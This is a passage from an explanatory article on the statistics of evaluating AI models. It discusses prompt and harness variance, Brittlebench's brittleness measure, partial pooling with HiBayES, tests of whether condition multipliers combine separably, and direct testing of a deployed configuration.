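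The result also depends on the scale. The sum above adds percentage points, but when Messing refitted the MMLU model on the log-odds scale, the prompt share rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

A variance component can indicate how wrong a table of multipliers would be. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Messing estimated the standard deviation of the model×harness term at 3.5 points from six harnesses. A deviation of that size changes the number of failures by about 18% for a model that fails 20% of the tasks, and by 70% for one that fails 5% (computed). The benchmark's published intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same tasks, separate 4 of the 16 neighboring pairs of models, but none once harness variation is included.

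Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies the factors that will differ in deployment, to find out which of them produce the most variance. A pilot can show this roughly, but a handful of prompts is too few to estimate the variance among all prompts well. Even if the analyst knew the effects of four prompts exactly, and those effects were normally distributed, the true variance could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to 14 times it (computed).

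### Brittlebench and single runs

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a simpler decomposition. They altered benchmark questions in ways that keep the meaning, such as typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt and paraphrases, and recorded whether the model answered each version correctly. They then split the variance of these right-or-wrong results in two:

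total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item

If a model gets an item right in every version, or wrong in every version, the item adds nothing to the second part. If it gets the item right in 80% of versions, the item's variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Romanou and colleagues call the second part's share of the total *brittleness*.

Brittleness is roughly one half for most of the open models tested and above one quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It exceeds one half on MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

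Each item ran only once in each version, so brittleness also includes run noise. A model with an 80% chance of answering an item correctly, whatever the wording, would get it right in some versions and wrong in others, and the decomposition would attribute all 0.16 of that variance to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their figure as an upper bound. Running every version twice would fix this. Half the rate at which identical runs disagree estimates the noise, which the analyst can then subtract. Setting the temperature to 0, as Romanou and colleagues did for Claude, may not be enough. Messing cites earlier work in which accuracy at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of up to nine points between runs.

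Even without noise, brittleness wouldn't show whether a format raises the failure rate. Typos that turn 10% of the items from correct to incorrect can produce similar brittleness to typos that turn 5% from correct to incorrect and another 5% from incorrect to correct, but only the first kind increases the total number of failures.

This also helps explain how prompts can account for 2.7% of the variance on MMLU in one study and more than half in the other. Messing's 2.7% is a share of the variance in average scores over 200 questions, where flips on individual questions mostly cancel. Romanou and colleagues measure the variance of single answers, and they use harsher alterations and different models.

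Romanou and colleagues also applied two alterations in a row to the MMLU questions for one small model, Qwen3 8B. Some pairs cut accuracy by up to 45%, far more than single alterations did. The researchers didn't compare these drops with an additive or multiplicative prediction, so their size alone doesn't establish an interaction. The result also depended on which alteration came first, so a factorial design with such conditions needs a separate cell for each order.

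### Partial pooling

An analyst with few runs per cell can estimate each interaction separately, which is noisy, or assume that there are none. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that uses the interactions in the whole experiment to judge how large a typical one is. If log interaction ratios scatter around zero with standard deviation σ, and one of them has standard error SE, then

pooled log ratio = own log ratio × σ² / (σ² + SE²)

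In the example with 1,000 runs per cell, the interaction ratio was 2 and the SE was 0.43. If σ is 0.5, the pooled estimate is 1.5. If σ is 0.1, most interactions in the experiment change the failure rate by less than 10%, so an observed doubling is most likely noise and the pooled estimate shrinks to 1.04. With 100 times as many runs, the pooled estimate would stay near 2 for σ = 0.5 and be about 1.8 for σ = 0.1.

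*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for AI evaluations. It fits hierarchical Bayesian models, in which the effects of single coding benchmarks, for example, come from a distribution shared by all coding benchmarks. Most of the paper's examples use log-odds, so effects that add in the model multiply the odds of success.

Hierarchical models mainly help by keeping estimates stable when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that, on an agent benchmark, a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results. Stable estimates can still be wrong, however, because a strong prior (the assumption about likely values before seeing the data)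 also keeps estimates from changing.

The choice of prior matters most for interactions. In their examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior for the spread between domains that puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. They had thousands of answers, enough to outweigh this prior, and estimated accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Using the same prior for interactions measured with a few dozen failures would be close to assuming separability.

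Their rule for equivalence has a similar problem. They suggest that two models perform equally if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. With very little data on one model, its interval will be wide enough to contain almost any other, so the models can meet the rule even when there is too little data to show that they perform equally. Pilditch's comparison of full and shortened runs instead uses a range of differences too small to matter, like the band from 0.8 to 1.25 above.

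For an untested combination, partial pooling predicts no interaction on average, with an uncertainty of σ. This is reasonable only if untested combinations resemble the tested ones. In the harness experiments, pooling over the other nine models would have given no indication of how badly Qwen3.8 27B did in Goose.

A statistical model helps even less with an entirely new condition. Luettgau and colleagues model how reasoning effort affects four language models' success on GAIA, but they ran two of them only without reasoning. The estimates for those two depend almost entirely on the prior, which allows one extra level of effort to multiply the odds of success by anything from about 1/7 to 7 (computed). According to NIST's *New Report*, on the US standards institute's 2026 guide to evaluation statistics, a related class of statistical models relies on more assumptions than simple averages but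 gives more precise estimates.

### A test of separability

An analyst can test whether multipliers predict unseen combinations of conditions by fitting them to some combinations and predicting the error rates of the others. Maia Polo and colleagues used a similar approach to reduce the number of runs. They gave each prompt template and each question one parameter, added the two on the log-odds scale, and fitted the model to a small, balanced sample of template-question pairs. With the budget of two ordinary MMLU evaluations, they could accurately estimate the spread of performance over 100 templates. These estimates could be accurate even if templates and questions interact, because prediction errors on individual questions can cancel in a template's total.

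For condition multipliers, the analyst would first fix the tasks, the baseline and the scale, and choose the cells to hold out before seeing any results. Some should be random and some should resemble planned deployments. The fitted cells then give a baseline and one multiplier per condition, and the analyst calculates an error for each held-out cell:

error = log(observed failure rate / predicted failure rate)

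These prediction errors would vary by chance even without interactions. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.5, and the standard errors of the fitted and held-out rates would by themselves produce a standard deviation of 0.3. The remaining standard deviation is √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4, which estimates how far interactions typically shift the failure rate from its prediction.

The analyst can include this scatter when predicting the failure rate of an untested combination. If the multipliers predict a 6% failure rate with a standard error of 0.25, the usual interval runs from 3.7% to 9.8%. Including the scatter raises the standard error to √(0.25² + 0.4²) = 0.47 and widens the interval to 2.4% to 15%. If that is too wide for the decision at hand, the multipliers are not separable enough for that decision, regardless of the result of a significance test.

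The choice of held-out cells depends on how the multipliers will be used. Holding out random cells from one model tests whether the multipliers hold across combinations of conditions on that model. Testing whether they hold for a new model requires holding out entire models and predicting each from its own baseline and the other models' multipliers. Similarly, testing whether they hold for a new type of task requires holding out entire task types. With five models there are only five such tests across models, so the estimated scatter will be rough.

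If every prediction depends on a single baseline cell, as in the formula that Jadhav and colleagues used, a chance error in that cell shifts all the prediction errors together. Fitting all the cells jointly, with extra runs at baseline, reduces this problem. If a model with pairwise interactions predicts worse than one without them, the reason may be too few cells, as with Liu's 32 combinations of agent components. The size of the prediction errors is more informative than which model predicts better.

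### Testing only the deployed configuration

A team that has already chosen its configuration can skip the multipliers and run only that cell. In the example with failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 12%, splitting 3,000 runs across the first three cells gives a predicted joint rate of 6%, with an interval from 2.6% to 13.8%. Using all 3,000 runs on the joint cell gives 12%, with an interval from about 10.8% to 13.2%, and requires no assumption about interactions.

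The advantage of measuring the joint rate directly grows when failures are rare. With a baseline of 1 in 10,000, predicting the joint rate to within a factor of 2.3 takes about 300,000 runs in the other three cells. Measuring it directly takes about 5,000, because the harmful conditions make failures more common in that cell. If the effects did multiply, the joint rate would be half as high, and measuring it directly would still take only about 9,000 runs.

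Direct testing becomes impractical when there are many configurations. A provider whose customers choose their own prompts, tools and context lengths can't test every combination, and neither can a team that is still deciding what to build. Even a single product covers many combinations if its users send both short questions and long documents, so a direct test has to sample requests in the proportions the product will receive. The team also can't tell from the result which condition to change or what will happen if the mix of requests shifts.

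A team can divide its runs between the two approaches. A fractional experiment with few runs per cell can rank the candidate configurations and identify conditions that seem to interact. The team can then use most of its runs to test the configuration it intends to deploy, and use the error rate measured there instead of the predicted rate.
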